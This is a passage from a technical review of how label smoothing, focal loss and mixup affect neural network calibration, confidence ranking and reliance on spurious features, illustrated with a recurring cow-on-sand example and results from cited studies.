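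Müller and colleagues also examined what smoothing does to the last hidden layer, whose activations the network turns into logits. Smoothing sets a target for the gap between the correct logit and each of the others. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the target gap is ln(0.9001/0.0001), about 9.1, for every wrong class. One can think of each class as having a template in the last hidden layer. They argue that smoothing draws each training example towards the template of its own class and keeps it equally far from all the others.

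To see this, they projected the activations onto a plane through three templates, in one case those for toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. Without smoothing, the examples vary continuously between the poodles and the fish, so one could in principle read off how much a given poodle resembles a tench. With smoothing, this variation almost disappears. They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits carries about which of 600 training pictures of airplanes and dogs the network was given. The maximum is ln 600, or 6.4. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with smoothing, to slightly above ln 2, or 0.69, the value if the logits encode only the class.

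This loss matters in distillation, where a small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error rate (0.59 per cent) than one trained with dropout, another regulariser (0.67 per cent), but its student had a higher error rate (0.91 per cent) than the dropout teacher's student (0.74 per cent).

Later studies disagreed about how harmful this is. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduced the tight clusters but found that the clusters of similar classes also move further apart, which makes those classes easier to distinguish. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) examined the conflicting claims and found that, at higher distillation temperatures, a smoothed teacher causes the student's representations to spread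 towards similar classes.

None of these studies included conflict inputs, but the erasure could affect them. Density-aware calibration depends on traces of the animal in the inner layers. If smoothing packs all the camel images into one tight cluster, those traces might disappear along with other differences within the class. But Müller and colleagues found that a cluster that was tight for training images spread towards the centre for new ones, so a cow on sand could still fall between the clusters if the network uses the animal at all.

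### Accepted errors

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of this for label smoothing in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They trained two kinds of image classifier on ImageNet, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S-16. They also trained a network to label each pixel of the street scenes in the Cityscapes data set. Within each set-up they varied only α, and they left out mixup because it also changes the labels.

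At full coverage, smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate slightly. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks quickly became worse than the ordinary ones, and larger values of α made them worse still. At a limit of 1 per cent errors among accepted predictions, all the smoothed ImageNet models had coverage close to zero. In one street scene, both the smoothed and the ordinary network labelled part of a sidewalk as road, but the ordinary network was much less certain about the mistake.

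The ideal output preserves the order of the predictions, so Xia and colleagues look for the cause in how training approaches it. They compare the gradients of the smoothed and the ordinary loss with respect to the logit of class k. The difference is

α q_k − α/K

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a larger difference pushes the logit down more. For the top logit, q_k is the probability that the prediction is right. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the difference is 0.0899 for a prediction that is right with probability 0.9 and 0.0399 for one that is right with probability 0.4. These two predictions can have the same confidence during training, because the network does not fit all its data equally well. Smoothing then pushes down the top logit of the more reliable prediction more than twice as strongly, which makes the less reliable one look better by comparison.

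Results on test images support this explanation. Among predictions with similar confidence, the smoothed network's top logits were higher on errors than on correct answers, while the ordinary network's were about equal on both.

On inputs that the network fits less well, the problem grew. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and let ResNet-50 accept the most confident tenth:

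| Training | Sketches accepted | Errors among them | Error rate on accepted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) | 1.2% |
| α = 0.1 | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) | 2.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) | 3.3% |
| α = 0.3 | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) | 3.8% |

Smoothing moved unfamiliar inputs up the ranking here, although it is meant to make a network more cautious. The effect was weaker in the vision transformer. Ordinary labels also did better in small two-class experiments on customer data and film reviews, but the networks for customer data made so few errors that their curves are imprecise.

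This evidence bears on concept ambiguity only indirectly, because ranking errors and flagging conflict inputs are different tasks. For the cow on sand, a perfect ranking of errors would accept "camel" as correct if the labellers meant the ground and reject it if they meant the animal. A signal of concept ambiguity should flag the picture in both cases. A sketch lacks colour and texture but doesn't combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, so it isn't a conflict input.

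The gradient explanation also barely applies to a confounded training set. With clean labels and two classes, q_k is 1 for the labelled class of every picture, so at α = 0.1 the difference is 0.05 for all of them. Smoothing therefore suppresses all training pictures equally, and the set contains no conflict inputs to suppress.

### Repairing the ranking with logit normalisation

Xia and colleagues found that a simple correction after training undoes most of the damage. Logit normalisation subtracts the average logit from all the logits, divides them by their overall size and uses the largest result in place of the softmax confidence:

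score = max_k v_k / (Σ_k |v_k|^p)^(1/p)

where v_k is the logit after the subtraction. A search on validation data chooses the exponent p.

Unlike the softmax, this score depends on the height of the logits. The softmax gives the same probabilities for three large logits of 5, 1 and 1 as for 7, 3 and 3, because it depends only on their differences. Dividing the top logit by the size with p = 2 gives 5/√27 = 0.96 for the first set and 7/√67 = 0.86 for the second. Subtracting the average would cancel this difference if there were only three logits, but with 1,000 classes a few large logits can dominate the score while hardly affecting the average. At equal softmax confidence, a higher top logit therefore means a lower normalised score. In a smoothed network, errors tend to have the higher top logits, so normalisation moves them down the ranking. It hardly changes the ranking of an ordinary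 network, where the top logit carries no such extra information.

The same correction cannot reveal the animal in a network that relies on the ground. With two classes, subtracting the average from the logits leaves m/2 and −m/2, where m is the margin. The score is then 2^(−1/p) for every input, so it cannot reveal anything. With more classes, the correction still cannot reveal a feature that the network ignores, because the logits do not depend on that feature.

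When the network uses a feature weakly, the normalised score barely differs between agreement and conflict inputs. Suppose there are ten animals, each with its own ground, and a linear classifier with the earlier strengths of 3 for the ground and 1 for the animal. On an agreement input, one class gets all the evidence. On a conflict input, the ground's class gets nine tenths of the evidence and the animal's class gets one tenth. With p = 2, the normalised score is 0.949 on agreement inputs and 0.943 on conflict inputs.

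Contrast multiplies all the logits by the same factor, which cancels in the score but changes the softmax confidence. If smoothing with α = 0.1 has set the agreement gap at ln 91 = 4.51, a vivid conflict input (contrast 1.2) gets a confidence of 0.93 and a faint agreement input (contrast 0.6) gets 0.62. Normalisation puts these two inputs in the right order. Real pictures vary in much more than contrast, however, and that variation could easily hide a gap of 0.006. The gain also comes from the normalisation, which would work equally well on the same linear classifier trained with ordinary labels.

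### Losses that aim at a fixed margin

Much of this argument assumes that the loss does not influence which feature the network uses. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give a serious reason to doubt this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They constructed examples with a stable feature, which always equals the label, a shortcut, which is ten times larger and agrees with the label in 90 per cent of examples, and 298 numbers of pure noise. A linear classifier trained with ordinary cross-entropy got all 1,000 training examples right, but its accuracy was below 40 per cent on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time.

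The classifier had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. Cross-entropy allows this because it only requires every margin to be large, even if the margins are very unequal. Puli and colleagues therefore tried four "margin control" losses, which fall until the margin reaches some threshold and rise beyond it, pushing all the margins towards the same value. With these losses, the linear classifier relied on the stable feature and reached perfect or nearly perfect test accuracy.

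The smoothed loss has the same shape, with its threshold at 2.94. Label smoothing was not among the four losses, but the result suggests that it too could shift a network from relying on the ground to relying on the animal, and so change r.

Margin control also helped on realistic data. Puli and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where a classifier does worst. On Waterbirds, where networks distinguish water birds from land birds and the background usually matches the bird, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8 per cent with ordinary training to between 75.9 and 80.5 per cent, depending on the loss. It rose from 72.8 to between 79.4 and 82.8 per cent for classifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, and from 60.1 to between 67.8 and 69.9 per cent for detecting toxic online comments. Each figure is an average of only two runs.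 The gains persisted when the researchers chose the training settings without shortcut labels.

One of the four losses, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the squared logit. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) had already tested it on images with an artificial dominant feature. Accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher than with weight decay, but because tuning used the test set, this is better evidence that spectral decoupling can help than of how much it helps.

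### When the shortcut has no exceptions

Puli and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier in their set-up has fewer weights than training examples and the same margin b on every example, it uses only the stable feature. Leaving out the noise, the core of the proof is two equations. Let the stable feature contribute u to the margin and the shortcut v. Then

u + v = b, where the shortcut agrees with the label

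u − v = b, where it disagrees

Together the equations imply v = 0. The second equation comes from inputs where the shortcut differs from the label, and the existence of such inputs is explicit in the proof. These are conflict inputs with labels. A data set that contains them isn't ambiguous in the sense used here, because the labels already show which feature is right.

If the correlation is perfect, the only remaining constraint is u + v = b, which any split of b between the two weights satisfies. The noise doesn't help, since each step of gradient descent still changes the weights of the shortcut and the stable feature in a 10 to 1 ratio. If the weights start at zero, r is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. With α = 0.1, a smoothed classifier would then follow the shortcut on a conflict input with confidence 0.947, compared with 0.95 on agreement inputs.

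A few exceptions can make a large difference in ordinary training. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023), worst-group accuracy on versions of Waterbirds fell from 71.3 per cent when the correlation between bird and background was 95 per cent to 48.7 at 99 per cent and 30.3 at 100 per cent. The accuracy at 95 per cent is close to the 70.8 per cent from which margin control started. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that in a small two-layer network, a simple shortcut inevitably dominates a more complex true rule when the correlation is as strong as possible. Neither paper tests margin control, so how it performs on deep networks when the training data has no exceptions remains an open question.

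The thresholds and penalties in margin-control losses would also be harder to tune. Puli and colleagues selected them by accuracy on validation data, but when bird and background are perfectly correlated in that data, a classifier that follows the background scores as well as one that follows the bird.

A fixed margin can still change which feature a classifier uses if the strength of one feature varies. Suppose the ground has strength 2 in half of the training pictures and 4 in the other half, while the animal always has strength 1. The margins are then 2w_a + w_b and 4w_a + w_b, and both can equal 2.94 only if w_a, the weight on the ground, is zero. If the smoothed classifier is trained for long enough, it uses only the animal and calls the cow on sand a cow. Ordinary cross-entropy leads to a ground weight twice the animal weight, so the classifier calls the same cow a camel.

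The objection therefore holds to this extent even for perfectly confounded data. But smoothing selects whichever feature varies less, regardless of what the labellers meant, so it would select the ground if the animal varied and the ground did not. Smoothing also removes a useful difference in confidence. With ordinary labels, the relative margins are 5 and 9 for agreement inputs and 3 and 7 for conflict inputs, so the AUROC is 0.75. With smoothed labels, all of these inputs get a confidence of 0.95, so the AUROC is 0.5.

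## Focal loss: less weight on examples already classified well

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each training example by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the labelled class:

L = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

Here p is the probability the network gives to the labelled class, and γ is a number the engineer chooses. With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the loss of an example with p = 0.9 is 100 times smaller than under cross-entropy, while the loss of a misclassified example in a two-class problem is at most four times smaller.

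Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced focal loss in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* to train object detectors, not to improve calibration. Some detectors check about 100,000 locations in a picture, of which only a few contain an object. Most of the empty locations are easy to recognise, but their small losses add up and can outweigh the losses from the rare objects. Focal loss almost removes the easy locations from the total. Lin and colleagues call this the opposite of a robust loss, which gives less weight to the examples with the largest errors in case they are outliers.

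*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues, 2020) then used focal loss to make networks less overconfident. With γ = 3, the ECE of a 50-layer network fell from 17.5 to 5.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, from 4.4 to 1.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 15.3 to 1.9 per cent on a reduced version of ImageNet. But on a two-class task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, the ECE rose from 7.4 to 16.1 per cent. The best temperature for the network trained on that task was 0.5, so focal loss had made it underconfident.

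### How the gradient shrinks

With two classes, p = σ(m), where m is the margin in favour of the labelled class, and the derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). Differentiating the focal loss with respect to p and multiplying by p(1 − p) gives

dL/dm = −(1 − p) · g(p)

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

The slope of cross-entropy is −(1 − p), so g is the ratio of the two gradients. Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the same ratio holds for the weights of a network's last layer with any number of classes. For γ = 3 it has these values:

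| Probability of the labelled class | Gradient relative to cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.29 |
| 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.056 |
| 0.95 | 0.0005 |

Under focal loss, an example that the network gets badly wrong produces a slightly larger gradient than it would under cross-entropy. An example with p = 0.95 produces a gradient about 2,000 times smaller than it would under cross-entropy.

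### Clean labels: slower growth but no ceiling

The ratio is small near p = 1 but reaches zero only at p = 1. So if the cow and camel data contain no label errors, the loss keeps falling as confidence rises and is lowest at a confidence of 1. With label smoothing, the loss is instead lowest at a fixed margin.

Focal loss greatly slows the growth of the margin. In the two-feature model with strengths of 3 and 1, trained with very small steps, focal loss with γ = 3 reaches an agreement margin of only about 1.7 in the number of steps cross-entropy takes to reach 5. Its confidence is then 0.85 on agreement inputs and 0.80 on the cow on sand, compared with 0.993 and 0.982 for cross-entropy. Because the loss depends only on the margin, r is still 0.8, so the 19-point drop on the cow on sand is not a response to the conflict. Focal loss would need about 200,000 times as many steps to reach a margin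 of 5, and both confidences would then be the same as with cross-entropy.

Label smoothing could change r if the strength of the ground varied from picture to picture. Focal loss doesn't have this effect in the long run. At a large margin m, focal loss is approximately e^(−(γ+1)m) and cross-entropy is approximately e^(−m), so focal loss behaves like cross-entropy with every margin multiplied by γ + 1. In the earlier example where the ground has strength 2 or 4, training with either loss ends with a ground weight twice the animal weight.

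### Noisy labels: an optimum of 0.75

Now suppose again that 2 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, and that the network fits the average label rather than memorising the errors. Cross-entropy is lowest at a confidence of 0.98, where the pull of the many correct labels balances the pull of the few wrong ones. Focal loss upsets this balance because the wrong labels are the hard examples. With γ = 3, g is 0.00003 for a correct label at that point and 1.17 for a wrong one, so the wrong labels pull about 37,000 times harder in total. Confidence falls to the value q at which the two pulls are equal:

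0.98 · (1 − q) · g(q) = 0.02 · q · g(1 − q)

The solution is q ≈ 0.745. If the network uses only the ground (r = 1), its confidence on the cow on sand is also 0.745. With r = 0.8, it is 0.70. The network's confidence is similarly low on ordinary pictures, 98 per cent of which it classifies in agreement with their labels, so neither value shows doubt specific to the cow on sand.

Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, explain this in terms of proper losses. A loss is strictly proper if the true class probabilities are the only output that minimises it. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, but they prove that focal loss is not for any γ above 0. With two classes, the optimal confidence is too low unless the true probabilities are equal or one of them is 1. With many classes it can also be too high, but only when the top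 probability is below one half. The optimum still ranks the classes correctly, so focal loss leads to the most accurate predictions.

They also derive a formula that recovers the true probabilities from the optimal output. It replaces each probability v with v/g(v) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This changes a confidence of 0.745 to 0.98, and the cow on sand's 0.70 to about 0.96, the same value that temperature scaling gave for r = 0.8. The formula removes the doubt that focal loss added to both kinds of input and leaves the difference due to r.

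Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that focal loss succeeds on image benchmarks, even if the wrong probabilities minimize it, because its underconfidence cancels the overconfidence of large networks. On CIFAR-10, the best γ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. With only a tenth of the training data, the best γ for the 110-layer network rose to 3. On 30 other data sets, focal loss was mostly worse than cross-entropy.

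### A temperature built into the loss

*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) makes the cancellation more precise by showing that focal loss equals a proper loss applied to the network's probabilities after a fixed function has raised the confidence. Training with focal loss is therefore the same as adding this function as a final layer, training with the proper loss, and removing the layer before use.

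With two classes, the function is almost identical to temperature scaling with

1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85

For γ = 3, this gives T ≈ 0.27. In the noisy example, a confidence of 0.745 corresponds to a margin of 1.07. Dividing that margin by 0.27 raises it to 3.97, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.98. Removing the layer softens every prediction by the same factor, regardless of the image.

This explains the film-review result well. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the best temperature was 1.8 for the network trained with cross-entropy and 0.5 for the one trained with focal loss. Multiplying 1.8 by 0.27 gives 0.49. In image tasks with more classes, Komisarenko and Kull put the built-in temperature at about 0.4 to 0.5 for common values of γ. Networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5, so the product is close to 1 and focal loss appears well calibrated without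 further adjustment. In Komisarenko and Kull's CIFAR-100 experiments, the best temperature was 1.45 with cross-entropy and fell to 1.15, 0.91 and 0.65 with focal loss at γ = 1, 3 and 7.

With three or four classes, the function matches temperature scaling less closely, differing by up to 8 percentage points at high γ. It can also reorder inputs somewhat, as a temperature can. With two classes, it always preserves the order of inputs, so adding or removing it cannot change an AUROC.

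### Rankings of novel inputs and errors

The equivalence is limited because the proper loss inside focal loss isn't cross-entropy. A network trained on it may learn different features, and there is evidence that it does. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested how well the entropy of their probabilities separated CIFAR-10 test photographs from photographs of house numbers. For a 110-layer network, the AUROC was 0.617 with cross-entropy, 0.597 with cross-entropy and temperature scaling, and 0.967 with focal loss at γ = 3. Uniform softening can't explain such a large change in ranking. The gain was much smaller for a wider network, which scored 0.968 with cross-entropy and 0.982 with focal loss.

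House numbers are new to these networks, whereas a picture of a cow on sand shows a familiar animal on familiar ground. A network with richer features might detect that the combination is unusual, or it might still rely on the ground, and this experiment can't show which.

*Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) reports that focal loss reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 14.98 to 5.66 per cent. But it also found that popular calibration methods often made confidence less useful for telling wrong predictions from right ones.

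### Exceptions as hard examples

The best argument for focal loss as a remedy is that exceptions to a shortcut are hard examples. Suppose that 5 of every 100 training pictures are conflict inputs labelled with the animal, and that a network relying on the ground gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 on these and 0.95 on the rest. The exceptions then contribute about 49 per cent of the total gradient magnitude under cross-entropy and 99.96 per cent under focal loss with γ = 3.

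If the training set has no exceptions, focal loss only changes the speed of learning and the balance between easy and hard agreement inputs. If it has exceptions, the weighting could help a network learn from them, but it applies equally to mislabelled pictures, as in the noisy example.

Even with exceptions, the effect may be temporary. In the two-feature model, a linear classifier trained for long enough on these pictures with either focal loss or cross-entropy ends up using only the animal, because training eventually moves towards the weights that maximise the smallest margin. The same reasoning applies to the example by Puli and colleagues in which a linear classifier memorised the exceptions. Unlike their margin-control losses, focal loss has no target margin, so with long training it should produce the same classifier as cross-entropy.

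A search for papers from 2025 onwards found none that measured focal loss on data with a spurious correlation. An earlier benchmark, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), includes focal loss among 20 training methods. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments, worst-group accuracy was 61.9 per cent with focal loss and 63.2 per cent with ordinary training, and the ECE was almost the same (7.7 and 7.8 per cent). These results provide little evidence about shortcuts, because Yang and colleagues classify the data set as one with unevenly represented groups and classes rather than a spurious correlation.

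A closer test comes from language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. In *Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics*, Rajič, Stresec and colleagues (2022) trained the language model BERT on MNLI, a collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs. They counted only about 250 counterexamples in MNLI to three simple, similar rules. One of these rules is that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words occur in the first. They then tested BERT on HANS, a data set in which the rules give the wrong answer for half of the pairs. For example, this rule wrongly implies that "The secretary supported the judge" follows from "The secretary and the judge supported the lawyer".

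Accuracy on HANS rose with γ up to 5, which looks like support for the argument. Separating the pairs by whether the rules are right changes the picture. These figures average over the three rules:

| γ | Accuracy on HANS | Where the rules are right | Where the rules are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.2% | 99.6% | 4.8% |
| 2 | 54.9% | 98.6% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 92.0% | 27.1% |
| 10 | 56.2% | 19.8% | 92.7% |

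At γ = 10, BERT answers "does not follow" for most pairs of both kinds, so it has replaced one bias with another. Softening may be part of the cause. MNLI has three labels, two of which count as "does not follow" in HANS. If the test adds the probabilities of those two, softening can change the answer without BERT having learned anything about the rules. For example, an output of 0.45 for "follows" and 0.30 and 0.25 for the other labels would count as "does not follow", because the other two add up to 0.55. Rajič and colleagues did observe that, as γ grew, the probability of the correct answer moved towards 0.5 on ordinary test pairs as well as on HANS.

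Most of the gain also depended on when training stopped. The results in the table come from models saved when validation loss was lowest. Without this early stopping, cross-entropy reached 64.8 per cent on HANS and the best focal-loss model reached 65.2 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Rajič and colleagues also chose that model's γ by its score on HANS. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI test pairs fell as γ rose, so someone without examples that break the rules would have had no reason to choose a high value.

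They then added labelled HANS pairs to the training data, which gave focal loss more exceptions to emphasise. With 100 pairs, the results varied too much to rank the values of γ. With 1,000 pairs, cross-entropy reached 94.2 per cent on HANS, while focal loss reached 88.2 per cent at γ = 1, 82.7 per cent at γ = 2 and 67.6 per cent at γ = 5. Early stopping may have held back the focal-loss models here too. Ordinary training also benefits from exceptions in images. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.4 per cent on Waterbirds when bird and background matched in only 70 per cent of the pictures.

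## Mixup: training on blends of examples

Mixup changes the training pictures as well as their labels. At each step of training it takes pairs of examples at random, blends each pair, and trains the network on the blends instead of the originals:

x̃ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

ỹ = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

Here x_i and x_j are the pixel values of the two pictures, and y_i and y_j are their labels, written as probabilities. The proportion λ is a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every proportion is equally likely. A small α, such as 0.2, puts most draws close to 0 or 1, so most blends look much like one of the two pictures. A very large α puts nearly all draws close to one half.

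With λ = 0.7, mixup blends a photo of a cow on grass with a photo of a camel on sand, showing the cow and grass at 70 per cent strength and the camel and sand at 30 per cent. The label is 0.7 "cow" and 0.3 "camel", and the loss is cross-entropy against that label.

### What a blend of two confounded pictures contains

In this blend, the cow always has the same weight as the grass, and the camel the same weight as the sand. No value of λ can therefore produce the equivalent of a real cow on sand, where the cow and the sand appear at full strength with no trace of the camel or the grass.

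In the two-feature model, a camel on sand is (s_a, s_b) and a cow on grass is (−s_a, −s_b), so a blend with proportion λ of the camel is

(2λ − 1) · (s_a, s_b)

Every blend lies on the line through the two original examples, so each gradient descent step is still a multiple of (s_a, s_b). Strengths of 3 and 1 still give r = 0.8.

Mixup does limit the size of the margin. If the agreement margin is m, the blend has a margin of (2λ − 1)m in favour of "camel", and its loss is

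L = −λ ln σ((2λ − 1)m) − (1 − λ) ln σ(−(2λ − 1)m)

No single m fits all the blends exactly, because the best value is 2.03 for λ = 0.6, 2.75 for λ = 0.9 and 4.69 for λ = 0.99. Half of the random pairs are two pictures of the same class, which in this model blend into the same picture with its ordinary label. The loss on these pairs keeps falling as m grows. When λ is uniform, the average loss is lowest at m ≈ 3.54, which gives a confidence of 0.97. If the network uses only the ground (r = 1), the cow on sand also gets 0.97. With r = 0.8 it gets 0.94, and the AUROC with three levels of contrast stays at 0.67.

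Some variants of mixup cut and paste pictures instead of fading them together. CutMix replaces a rectangle of one picture with the matching rectangle of another and divides the label by area. If the rectangle contains a cow, covers the camel and fills 30 per cent of the picture, the result is a cow on sand labelled 0.3 "cow" and 0.7 "camel". A network trained on many such collages might learn to be less confident about real cows on sand, and that would be a response to the conflict between animal and background. But the 0.7 depends on the size of the rectangle, not on which concept the labellers meant, and a rim of grass or a sharp edge could let the network tell collages from photographs. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) similarly argues that both faded and pasted pictures differ so much from real ones that what a network learns from them about confidence carries over poorly. It proposes generating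 blends that keep each object whole.

### When the features vary in strength

The claim that fading never creates a conflict depends on the two features having the same ratio in every picture. Suppose half of the pictures have a ground of strength 4 and an animal of strength 1, and the other half have strength 2 for both. An equal blend of a camel of the first kind, (4, 1), and a cow of the second kind, (−2, −2), is (1, −0.5). The ground is now evidence for "camel" and the animal is evidence for "cow", so in this model the blend is a conflict input, and its label gives each class one half.

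A linear classifier minimises the mixup loss by giving every training picture the same margin, if some choice of weights can do so. With λ uniform, that margin is again 3.54. Equal margins in this example require 4w_a + w_b = 2w_a + 2w_b, so w_b is twice w_a, and the weights are 0.59 and 1.18. All agreement inputs then get a confidence of 0.97. A cow on sand of the first kind gets "camel" with confidence 0.765, and one of the second kind gets "cow" with the same confidence. The value of r is one third for both, and the ranking is perfect.

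Blending contributes little to this result. Label smoothing reaches the same split between the features without it, because its loss is also lowest when every picture has the same margin. Ordinary cross-entropy eventually makes the two weights equal, which gives relative margins of 4 and 5 on agreement inputs and 0 and 3 on conflict inputs, so its ranking is also perfect. All three methods benefit from the fact that a vivid ground comes with a faint animal in this data.

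If only the ground varies, a classifier trained with mixup ends up using only the animal, as one trained with label smoothing does. It classifies every cow on sand as a cow with a confidence of 0.97, and r returns to 1.

### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

Mixup began as a way to improve accuracy. *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati et al., 2019) was the first study of its effect on calibration. In an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, mixup with α = 0.4 lowered the ECE from 0.023 to 0.019 and raised accuracy from 95.1 to 96.2 per cent. On CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 lowered the ECE from 0.049 to 0.035. But with α = 1, the ECE rose to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.091 on CIFAR-100 because the networks became underconfident.

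They also tried blending the pictures while giving each blend the full label of whichever original made up more of it. This did not bring the same improvement in calibration, so the softened labels matter.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, explain when this softening helps. They study two classes whose inputs form round clouds of equal spread, and a linear classifier whose weights are the average of each input multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. They prove that mixup with suitable settings lowers the ECE when the classifier has about as many parameters as training examples, and raises it when there are far more examples than parameters. Larger networks also benefited more in their experiments on CIFAR-10.

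If the two classes are equally common, mixup, averaged over all pairs, multiplies this classifier's ordinary weights by the mean of λ² + (1 − λ)². For uniform λ this is 2/3, so mixup has the same effect as a temperature of 1.5. This improves calibration when the classifier is overconfident because it has too little data per parameter, but worsens it when the classifier has plenty of data and is already close to calibrated. Mixup doesn't change the direction of the weights, so r stays the same.

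If mixup mostly softens predictions, temperature scaling should be able to replace it, and comparisons should apply temperature scaling to both the mixup network and the ordinary one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, using four sizes of network, four image data sets and three values of α. Mixup had the lower ECE in nearly 60 per cent of cases before scaling, but the higher ECE in nearly 82 per cent after scaling. For a 152-layer network on CIFAR-100, mixup with α = 1 lowered the ECE from 11.7 to 7.55 per cent before scaling, but after scaling the ECE was 2.42 per cent for the ordinary network and 3.52 per cent for the mixup network.

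Wang and colleagues trace this to a form of label smoothing inside mixup. They split each blend into a fixed part, which shrinks the picture and its label towards the training-set averages, and random noise with a mean of zero. With uniform λ and two equally common classes, the fixed part reduces each picture to three quarters of its contrast and sets the target for the labelled class to 0.875, the same target as label smoothing with a share of 0.25. In tests of the separate ingredients, versions with softened labels had much larger errors after temperature scaling than versions with full labels, but the full-label versions lost mixup's advantage in accuracy.

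A later comparison found the same pattern. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, trained a 101-layer network on three data sets. They also tested their own variant, which blends similar pictures strongly and dissimilar ones weakly. The figures are ECE in per cent:

| Data set | Ordinary, unscaled | Mixup, unscaled | Ordinary, scaled | Mixup, scaled | Similarity variant, scaled |
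|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.30 | 2.20 | 0.58 | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.33 | 5.77 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 4.03 | 5.49 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 1.06 |

The variant does better than ordinary training even after temperature scaling, so blending can improve calibration in ways a single temperature cannot. But its rule for choosing λ has no effect on the confounded pictures in the two-feature model, where blends lie on the same line whatever λ is.

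The strongest results in mixup's favour come from overlapping classes, where Chidambaram and Ge proved that temperature scaling can fail. In one of their experiments, two clouds of points in 300 dimensions almost coincided. Ordinary training with temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.469, mixup without scaling had 0.195, and a version of mixup that blends five points at a time had 0.102. When the clouds were far apart, ordinary training did better, with 0.041 against 0.116 for mixup. In another experiment, they gave some training images the label of a partner class. With half of the labels changed on CIFAR-10, the test cross-entropy was 5.95 for ordinary training with scaling and 1.77 for mixup.

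The size of that last gap is hard to trust. A very high temperature gives every class the same probability, so with ten classes the cross-entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, whatever the network has learned. A well-fitted temperature should do at least about as well on similar data. On CIFAR-100, equal probabilities would give a loss of 4.61, but the scaled network had a loss of 5.50 even without added noise. The search for a temperature probably stopped far from the best value.

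Blending helps here by spreading label noise over the region between the classes, but the clean confounded set has no label noise. Blending five of its pictures instead of two just gives another point on the same line.

### Mixup in ensembles

Averaging the predictions of several networks is another common way to improve calibration. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that adding mixup to three kinds of such ensembles made them more accurate but worse calibrated on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mixup had already lowered each network's confidence, and averaging lowered it further wherever the networks disagreed, so the ensembles were underconfident.

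They argue that mixup conflates two kinds of uncertainty. Softened labels train a network to treat the data as noisy, while an ensemble measures uncertainty about which model is right. Concept ambiguity is the second kind. If one network classifies by the ground and another by the animal, their average confidence on a cow on sand is 0.5, whether each is 97 or 99.995 per cent confident. If both classify by the ground, the average is as high as either network's confidence. Mixup changes neither case much. Getting the networks to use different features requires a different kind of training, which pushes the ensemble members to disagree.

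Wen and colleagues fixed the calibration by applying mixup only to classes where the ensemble is overconfident on validation data. With clean confounded data, validation accuracy would be 1 and confidence would be lower, so this rule would turn mixup off for both cows and camels.

### Lower confidence on unfamiliar pictures

Mixup also lowers confidence on some inputs unlike anything in the training set. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a 16-layer network on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and tested how well its confidence separated familiar photographs from novel inputs. Compared with ordinary training, mixup raised the AUROC slightly for photographs of classes absent from training, from 0.806 to 0.833, and much more for random noise, from 0.733 to 0.959.

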